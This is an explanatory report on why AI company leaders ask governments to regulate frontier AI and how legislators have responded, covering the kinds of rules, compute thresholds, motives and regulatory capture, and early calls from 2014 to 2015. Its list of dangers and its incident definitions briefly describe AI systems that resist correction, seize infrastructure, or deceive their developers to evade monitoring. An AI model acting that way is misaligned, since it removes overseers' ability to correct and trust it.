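# AI developers' calls for government oversight on grounds of existential risk, and how governments have responded

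## What AI companies ask governments to do, and the terms used

Leaders of artificial intelligence companies have warned since 2014, and much more often since 2023, that their technology could kill very large numbers of people or end human control over it. Many of them have asked governments to supervise, restrict or slow the work. In September 2026 the heads of three rival companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, were seeking more oversight from the US government. On 14 September President Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

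Some industry leaders disagreed. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

### The companies and the public bodies

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The ones that matter most here, with one supplier, are these:

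- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Altman is its chief executive.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Amodei runs it, and it sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.
- Meta, which owns Facebook, builds its own models under Zuckerberg.
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Musk's company and makes Grok.
- Nvidia designs most of the chips on which the others train their models.

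Congress can pass national laws, and the White House directs the federal agencies. One small agency that comes up often is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration renamed from the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI examines models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. State legislatures also matter, because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI and Congress has not.

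### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or of damage on a national scale, short of extinction. The executives' warnings often concern existential risk, while the laws address catastrophic risk and define it with numerical thresholds. According to CSIS, the usual threshold in current US state bills is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

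A company may therefore ask for a law because it fears for humanity and get one that sets its threshold at an event the size of a large industrial accident. This threshold is practical because a court can measure deaths and financial losses, but cannot wait for human extinction to decide whether someone broke the law. Amodei also distinguishes between these scales of harm in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares today's models to aircraft and cars, which can kill many people if badly built. He writes that later systems may look more like nuclear materials, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety", and may need stricter rules than he now proposes.

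Companies cite four dangers most often. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, built its whole proposal on them:

- **Cyberattack.** A model that finds flaws in software faster than people can repair them could let an attacker shut down banks, hospitals or power grids together. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model, Mythos, that could reportedly find thousands of such flaws on its own.
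- **Biological weapons.** A model could guide someone without the training through the making and spreading of a pathogen. Amodei considers this harder to manage than hacking, since the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender.
- **Loss of control.** A system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and resists correction, could take over computers, money or infrastructure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might seize the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.
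- **Automated AI research.** When AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones, a process called recursive self-improvement, the other three dangers may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. This one kills nobody directly.

State law covers only some of the risks on the list. The US bills included weapons and cyberattacks from the start, and California's 2025 law was the first to add loss of control. The risks that CSIS found in state bills do not include automated research, although the companies' most recent and most demanding requests address that danger.

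### The requests, from weakest to strongest

The term "regulation" covers requests that have little in common. The table lists them roughly in order of strength, with what each would require of AI companies and governments.

| Request | What the company must do | What the government must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety policy and test results | That the documents are true and the company follows them |
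| Incident reporting | Tell an agency about thefts, harm and dangerous behaviour by a deadline | That the company has not kept an incident to itself |
| Outside testing | Open its models and safeguards to an independent examiner | That the examiner is competent, independent and saw enough |
| Licensing | Get permission before it trains or releases a model | That the applicant meets a standard, before the work goes ahead |
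| Power to block a release | Hold back or withdraw a model when ordered | That this particular model is too dangerous |
| Legal speed limit | Wait before using a new model to build the next, or keep gains in capability to a set rate | What models do inside the company, and how capable each one is |
| Pause or ban | Stop training above a set level | That nobody is training in secret, at home or abroad |

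Lawyers call a law that requires both disclosure and incident reporting a transparency law. California's SB 53, the model for such laws, requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before they offer a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). The state needs few experts of its own to enforce this, but that also limits enforcement, because an official who has only the company's documents can spot a missing report but will struggle to spot a badly designed test. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a stricter standard, under which an outsider who reads the public report should reach much the same view of the risk as someone with all the company's information.

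California usually requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. Anthropic's list includes two kinds of incident that an outsider would have almost no way of noticing: the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and all a thief needs to run it) and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring.

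Under Anthropic's June proposal, each developer would regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic acknowledges in the proposal that a mature profession of such evaluators does not exist yet, and that companies may seek out lenient ones. A more intrusive version is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. The idea is borrowed from bank supervision. Legislators in New York and California each included mandatory outside evaluation in a draft bill and then removed it, while those in Illinois kept it.

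AI companies disagree about whether testing should come with the power to block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic published rival proposals eight days apart in mid-2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the sharp difference between them. OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment, while Anthropic would let the government block or reverse one. A bill by Senator Mark Warner falls between the two proposals. It would compel developers to give federal testers access but would not require approval before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

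Licensing requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model, whereas a power to block lets the developer release it unless the government forbids it. Licensing can therefore be the heavier burden, wherever it appears in the table, because it delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023. Anthropic's proposals include licences for evaluators but not for developers.

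A government's power to block AI models can be narrow or broad. Anthropic's June text gave legislators options for limiting it, such as letting an agency act only on listed failings, like a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and requiring it to ask a court for the remedy. By November, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block internal training and internal use as well as commercial releases, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. That is a large step, because a developer can use a model for research long before releasing it to customers.

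The legal speed limit is the newest request and the least worked out. Amodei suggests a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day wait on itself, which Amodei considers a small first step, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). To enforce such a rule, officials would have to decide what counts as "much more capable" and then monitor what a company's models do throughout the day. No transparency law gives them nearly that much access. A broader version of the idea, called pacing, is to slow gains in capability without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

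A pause or ban would stop AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls that "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Reports that "AI companies want to stop AI" usually conflate pacing with pausing.

### Compute thresholds

Every one of these rules needs a way to decide who must obey it. Most use a compute threshold, the amount of calculation in training above which the rule applies. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Take a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

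6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

This model would be just below California's threshold of 10^26 but well above 10^25, where the European Union's strictest duties start. If it were trained on twice as much text, it would exceed California's threshold too.

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. But training compute is only a proxy for danger. CSIS reports that the research group Epoch AI knew of three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. This count rests on outside estimates and may well be wrong, but if it is right, none of Anthropic's own models exceeded the 10^26 threshold in the California law it helped to pass. When Anthropic endorsed the law, it called 10^26 an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful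 models. Its 2026 proposal uses 10^25.

Most drafters also set a minimum company size, so that the rules exempt universities and start-ups. California's minimum is annual revenue of $500 million. European regulators can also classify a model below the compute threshold as dangerous. Warner's bill has no compute threshold and defines a frontier model by what it can do.

### Statutes, orders and promises

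A rule's legal form decides how long it lasts and what happens to a company that ignores it.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds companies until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, and it can carry penalties. For example, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). To become a federal statute, a bill must pass both houses of Congress and receive the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

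An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on companies only where Congress has already given the president that power, and the next president can cancel it. Joe Biden issued an order on AI oversight in 2023, and Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, but they may decline. Where an older statute supplies the power, though, the executive branch can act quickly without a new AI law. On 12 June 2026, for example, the government used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from two Anthropic models.

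A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The White House Accord of September 2026 is the main recent example. Trump called it "morally binding", but it lists no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

Preemption is when a federal law or order blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would have set aside state AI laws for three years, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Trump's order of December 2025 was less direct. It set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened some federal funding. States also preempt their own cities' rules, as SB 53 does with local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

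A request for federal regulation can amount to a request for less regulation if the federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws. If the federal law is a floor, states may pass stricter laws, but if it is a ceiling, even a weak federal law overrides stricter state ones. Two companies can therefore both "support a federal standard" and want opposite things. Anthropic says Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passes something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal.

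### Who is asking

A call for oversight is a public request by a developer's leaders or staff for government to supervise, restrict or slow frontier AI. Officials have reason to weigh such calls differently depending on who makes them.

A chief executive can make commitments on the company's behalf. When Amodei asked for embedded evaluators, he could promise in the same essay that Anthropic would admit them. Chief executives like him also have access to presidents. But they answer to shareholders, which adds to suspicions of regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry or its largest firms at the public's expense.

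Current employees cannot make promises on their company's behalf, but they know what happened inside it and may lose their jobs for sharing that knowledge. Legislators tend to treat them as potential witnesses. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, though New York's legislators removed similar protections from their bill before it became law.

People who have resigned no longer depend on their employer's goodwill. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and said he did so to speak freely about the dangers of AI. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months in this field, and some former employees still hold shares or are bound by confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's framework would forbid contracts that stop people from reporting safety concerns to the authorities, presumably including the agreements people sign when they leave.

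## Why a company might ask to be regulated

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, and its leaders may not fully know them either. But outsiders can see which bills the company supports, which clauses it tries to remove and what it does when no law compels it. Since different motives would lead to somewhat different behaviour, this record can provide evidence for or against each one.

### Belief in the danger

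The simplest explanation is that the executives believe their own warnings. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that he had worked on AI for twelve years because of its possible benefits, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still asked for slower progress. Some of his critics accept that he believes what he writes, including Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though Karpf does not give Altman or Musk the same credit.

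An obvious objection is that someone who thought a product might kill everyone would stop making it. Amodei answers that abstaining would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He may be right, but an executive who felt no fear could say the same, so his answer is weak evidence that he believes in the danger. Better evidence would be support for rules that cost the company money, precautions taken before anyone forces them, and the same message to legislators in private as in public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry influence, cites press reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

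A related motive is a duty to inform the public, since a developer's staff know things about unreleased models that nobody else can. In June Amodei called openness about the risks his duty. He argued that people worry about AI because they see real risks, and rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI merely needs "better marketing".

A company can publish what it likes about its own models, so it is less clear why a duty to inform would require a law. The best reason is that disclosing first puts a company at a disadvantage. If it reports ten dangerous incidents, it looks worse than a rival that reports none, even if the rival has simply kept quiet. On this hypothesis, a company would be expected to support compulsory reporting and whistleblower protection, and to publish unflattering results. Selective openness would be evidence against the hypothesis, and one expert told Wei and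 colleagues that companies pick out examples of responsible use partly to suggest that governments need not intervene.

### A race that no company can leave alone

A company might also want to slow down but be unable to do so without losing out to competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2019 paper in which Amanda Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it gains by not cooperating.

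In a simple illustration with invented numbers, two companies, A and B, each choose to develop carefully or to rush. If both make the same choice, they share the market and earn 10 each. If only one rushes, it earns 16 and the careful one earns 2. Each company that rushes also imposes an expected accident cost of 3 on both, because a disaster at one would damage the whole industry.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
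|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A loses 1, B earns 13 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 13, B loses 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A does better by rushing whatever B does. Rushing earns A 13 instead of 10 if B is careful, and 4 instead of a loss of 1 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 10 each by being careful. A promise from A to be careful does not help, because B would still do better by rushing.

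Now suppose the government sets a fine of 12 for rushing and catches half the companies that rush, so the expected fine is 6. If its rival is careful, a company now earns 7 by rushing and 10 by being careful. If its rival rushes, it loses 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Caution is better in both cases, so both companies choose it and earn 10, which is 6 more than each would earn without the law. Even a purely selfish company therefore has a reason to ask for the law.

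The result depends on enforcement. If inspectors catch only one offender in five, the expected fine falls to 2.4 and companies again do better by rushing. If they catch one in three, the expected fine is 4 and each company does best by copying the other, so it needs good reason to believe its rival is being careful before it will be careful itself. This may be why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to a slower pace.

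The model also supports an objection to the companies that invoke it. Let *c* be the accident cost that each rushing company adds, which was 3 above. Without a fine, rushing earns 16 − *c* against a careful rival, so caution earns more once *c* is above 6. Against a rushing rival, rushing earns 10 − 2*c* and caution earns 2 − *c*, so caution earns more once *c* is above 8. A company that really expected a catastrophe would put *c* far above 8 and slow down even if its rivals didn't. A company that warns of extinction and keeps racing must think either that the risk is smaller than its warnings suggest or that its own restraint would hardly reduce it. Amodei's point about authoritarian powers is a version of the second view.

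Real races also involve more than two companies. A rule that binds A and B leaves them exposed to a third company outside its reach, perhaps abroad. A voluntary pact also leaves its members exposed to domestic companies that decline to join. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that AI companies will form anything like the oil producers' cartel, and notes that Zuckerberg does not want to take part in one.

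A company in such a race should ask for rules that cover every serious competitor, care more about inspection than promises, and slow down only a little until the others do. Amodei's September plan roughly fits this pattern. Anthropic admits evaluators without waiting for other companies, but the plan makes limits on speed depend on coordination, first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments. A company that only wanted its rivals to slow down might propose much the same plan.

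### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Two companies in that position could sign a contract to be careful, but in the United States this might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider whether the agreement had any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm to it. An agreement to delay new models closely resembles a restriction of output.

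Felstead considers four ways a pause could happen, taken from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If each company decides on its own to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies contract to stop whenever one of them finds a dangerous capability, the risk is considerable. If they each sign up with the same outside auditor and promise to stop when any of its clients fails a test, the arrangement still resembles a joint restriction, but an independent auditor with objective tests would give them an argument for the more lenient standard. If a law requires the pause, complying does not violate antitrust law.

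A company might ask to be regulated to gain legal cover. An agreement that would raise both companies' payoffs from 4 to 10 may be a crime, while a statute with the same effect is lawful. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators which kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. In September 2026, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety, and wrote that governments need only permit the discussions (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

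On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for triple damages and an injunction, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements by the companies' executives, and present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

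The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety fears are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap bids would endanger the public. The Court ruled against the engineers, reasoning that Congress had made a "basic policy" decision to protect competition. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts this reasoning in its discussion of cooperation between AI laboratories.

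Many antitrust specialists doubt that the companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Most of the expert panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a letter giving the Justice Department's view of a particular plan. One panelist pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request "a ruse". Altman weakened the case for an exemption when he announced that OpenAI would not wait for one or for legislation.

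A company that only needs legal cover should ask for permission limited to safety and accept a statute as a substitute, while one that wants a cartel would want the permission to extend to release dates and prices. But slowing development partly means delaying releases, so even officials who trust everyone involved will find the boundary hard to draw. A US antitrust waiver would not settle the matter in Europe, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin points out.

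### Rules that keep competitors out

The best-known suspicion is that large companies want regulation because it hurts smaller ones. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025, and Vice President JD Vance, speaking in Paris that year, raised the same suspicion about large incumbents.

The theory of regulatory capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that an industry usually obtains the rules it lives under, and that these are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", rather than simply to correct market failures for the public. Readers now treat the article as the founding text on the subject, although Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

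Stigler argued that producers usually get their way on regulation because they are better organised than consumers. A few producers with a great deal at stake can agree among themselves, lobby, finance campaigns and offer officials jobs later, while consumers are numerous and poorly informed, and each loses too little to bother, as ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication on competition, explains. Another ProMarket article objects that Stigler "overclaims". Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version, in which even rules that improve safety can reduce competition. Peltzman's examples, summarised by Conversable Economist (2022), are US drug approval, whose costs established firms bear more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which drove many smaller banks out of business.

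A fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. Suppose that testing, audits and lawyers cost every AI company $20 million a year, regardless of its revenue. That figure is invented, but California does set an exemption threshold at $500 million in revenue.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, everyone covered | Cost as share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
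|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Medium | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Small | $100 million | 20% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the small company's cost as a share of revenue is 200 times the large company's. With the exemption, the small company pays nothing and gains a slight advantage. The pressure then falls on the medium company and on any firm approaching $500 million in revenue, which would face a $20 million cost if its sales grew by a few million dollars more.

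The exclusion hypothesis can be tested, because a company that wants to shut out small rivals should favour licences and expensive tests and resist exemptions. The strongest objection is that the cost of training already keeps small firms out. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the worry about exclusion "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars. An extra $20 million would raise the cost of such a run by 2 per cent.

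This objection does not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model or monitor its use, so a government can block it only before its release. A revenue exemption does not help a large company that publishes its weights. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so onerous that no cheap generic drug ever reaches the market. But people who fear open-weight models on safety grounds also point out that their release cannot be reversed. Anthropic's move in 2026 to a lower compute threshold, 10^25 operations, is just as ambiguous, since it covers more models that might be dangerous and also more competitors.

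The best-known account of how such motives combine is the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article on "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could lobby quietly or just enjoy the result, without ever having to meet the Baptists. Yandle's account does not settle whether the Baptists were right about drinking. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI. It argues that "Baptist" groups gradually turn lawmakers' attention towards harms and controls, which gives industry lobbyists a chance to shape the rules in their favour.

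### Milder rules, publicity and blame

A company may also ask for a mild law to avoid a severe one. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. A company with these motives would likely support regulation more strongly when a harsher bill is close to passing, and would likely ask Congress to preempt stricter state laws.

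Amodei gives a different reason for having started with disclosure rules. He writes that when Anthropic set itself fixed lists of safety requirements, those that mattered little could take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. He argues that it therefore made sense to wait for evidence before asking for binding tests. If that was the reason, a company should ask for stricter rules as the evidence arrives, whereas a company that backed disclosure rules to head off stricter ones should resist them.

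Warnings can also work as advertising. A warning that a product might overthrow governments also suggests that it could do commercial work, such as running a sales department, and investors may pay more attention to that suggestion. If companies issue warnings for this reason, the warnings should cluster around product launches and dwell on how powerful the models are, with little about embarrassing faults. Amodei's September essay fits only in part. It describes models of enormous power, but it also admits that Anthropic had milder versions of a serious incident at OpenAI. Frightening publicity also hurts a company when governments act on it, as Anthropic found in June when export controls cut non-citizens off from two of its models. And the executives who want "better marketing" for AI evidently think that frightening people is bad for business.

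The last suspected motive is to shift blame. If a model causes a disaster, its developer can point out that an official or a licensed evaluator approved it or, if Congress never acted, that the company asked for regulation. A company with this motive will want protection from lawsuits in return for compliance, or will try to place duties on the businesses that use its models. Experts described the second tactic to Wei and colleagues. Compulsory reports, however, create records that injured people can use in court, so a company that cared mainly about liability would have some reason to oppose disclosure.

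### What would count as evidence of capture

Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so it is easy to suspect regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that anyone alleging it should first state what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. A company's profit from a rule is therefore insufficient evidence of capture, as is a bad rule that the industry did nothing to bring about.

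Wei and colleagues adapted this approach for the fullest interview study of the question in AI. They held 17 interviews, including one group interview, in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. None of the interviewees then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI.

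| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, data and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Relying on the prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
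| Media capture | Shaping press coverage that then influences officials | 7 |

These are counts of opinions, and a channel that many experts mention may still have little effect. Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, the reverse of Stigler's classic case. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy, though there was little policy to capture in early 2024.

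Some of this is now out of date. One of the three thought that companies were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation, because their products were not yet commercially successful. By September 2026, Karpf could point to two consecutive profitable quarters at Anthropic.

More recent work also finds pressure towards weaker rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues) identified 249 instances of mechanisms it associates with capture, most often attempts to shape the debate and evasion or contentious readings of existing law. The arguments that most often accompanied them were those of companies that oppose regulation: that it stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why an AI regulator would be vulnerable to capture whichever way companies push: the technology changes fast, a few firms hold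 most of the resources, and officials who know how little they understand turn to those same firms for expertise.

People who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture can be self-interested too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some businesspeople who make this accusation, since investors and developers who prefer no rules benefit when the public distrusts everyone who asks for them.

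### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The closest precedent probably comes from the cigarette industry. In June 2009 Barack Obama signed a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, which made Marlboro and sold about half of the cigarettes in the country, had supported such a law for years, as had the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading health group. Philip Morris's main rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

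Their argument had merit. The law restricted advertising, which hurts a challenger more than a well-known brand. It required new products to pass a federal review but let those on the market by February 2007 stay. It also barred the agency from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero, which gave the whole industry some protection from the worst outcome.

This is a very good example of what Yandle described, but it would be hard to call it capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Philip Morris plainly acted in its own interest. Whether the law moved policy away from the public interest depends on the alternative, and health groups that had spent years trying to get the agency any authority over tobacco judged this law much better than none.

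The comparison with AI is imperfect. Researchers had proved the harm of smoking decades earlier, and Philip Morris had spent much of that time denying it. AI executives are warning of harms that mostly have not happened yet, so legislators cannot check these warnings against a death toll and rely more on the companies' word. The AI Accountability Lab's summary of *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* draws on the experience of tobacco and similar industries to recommend binding rules for contact between officials and companies.

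### Karpf's objection and Amodei's reply

Karpf thinks the debate over sincerity misses the main problem, which is that Amodei expects the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. He describes the September plan as a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise any that get in its way. In his view, Amodei has always wanted regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as a requirement that rivals adopt tests Anthropic already runs.

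Karpf's sharpest criticism is of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose ruinous fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If the AI companies pay them well, they will depend on the companies. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

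Amodei writes that Anthropic has studied the risks, told the public about them and argued for regulation, even when this brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. This is a weak reply to the charge of capture, because a company pursuing capture would also put up with the accusation. His proposals are a better reply, since he wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and his June plan would let officials block Anthropic's models as well as its rivals'.

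Amodei and Karpf both want AI companies to be bound by law, and Karpf's comparison with Enron applies mainly to the period before any law exists. They disagree about who should write the rules. Amodei offers a draft and asks legislators to act on it. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own rules, even if its leaders mean well. He cites Lina Khan, the former Federal Trade Commission chair, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

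### How sincerity and self-interest coexist

An AI company can be both the Baptist and the bootlegger, who are different people in Yandle's story. One clause may both reduce a danger and burden a competitor, and the executive who proposes it may want both results. People within a company may also have different motives. A safety researcher may draft a proposal out of fear, and a lobbyist may then decide which parts of it to fight for. One expert told Wei and colleagues that more self-interested actors can "accidentally or purposely" co-opt a genuine position in this way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise observes that capture need not involve corruption.

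Leaders' beliefs also adapt to their circumstances. Those who think their company is more careful than its rivals will easily conclude that the world is safer when it wins, and will then treat commercial success as a safety measure. They may be right, but this reasoning will rarely lead them to accept a serious loss, and they have little incentive to look for flaws in it.

A company's request for regulation is weak evidence of its motives if the regulation would both improve safety and shut out rivals. Its position is more informative when safety and profit conflict. If it backed a test that its own next model would probably fail, a wish to shut out rivals would be a poor explanation. Fear of catastrophe would be an equally poor explanation if the company opposed an exemption for small firms whose models posed no serious danger.

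## From the first warnings to the 2023 Senate hearings and their aftermath, 2014 to 2024

### Musk and Altman before ChatGPT

The first of these requests to attract much notice came from Elon Musk, who was then known for Tesla and SpaceX and did not yet run an AI company. On 24 October 2014 he took questions at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference on aeronautics. He guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was "increasingly inclined" to want regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. He did not propose a particular agency or rule. That June he had said that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not for profit, CBS News reported.

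A few months later, Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. The sequel came out in the first week of March 2015. The headline of Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) suggests that calls for AI regulation already seemed fashionable.

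In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the US government and all others to regulate the development of superhuman AI systems, although he thought they were probably decades away. He wanted a new agency because he believed the government had lost the technology industry's trust. Regulators would search the world for groups training a superhuman system, and companies would periodically show them what their models could do without revealing how. Past a certain point, developers would have to use computers cut off from any network, let outsiders review parts of the code and have a human approve each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman system would have to be incapable of harming humanity, and would watch for rival systems without acting against them. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such a system. He also wanted research funding for groups that complied.

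Several of these ideas, including outside review and a check on self-improvement, came back in 2023 and again in 2026. Altman thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts.

The posts are evidence that Altman wanted both safety and success for his own side from the start. He had no AI product to advertise or protect in March 2015, since he and Musk did not found OpenAI until that December. But he also wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and by the end of the year he had a laboratory that he presumably counted among the good guys.

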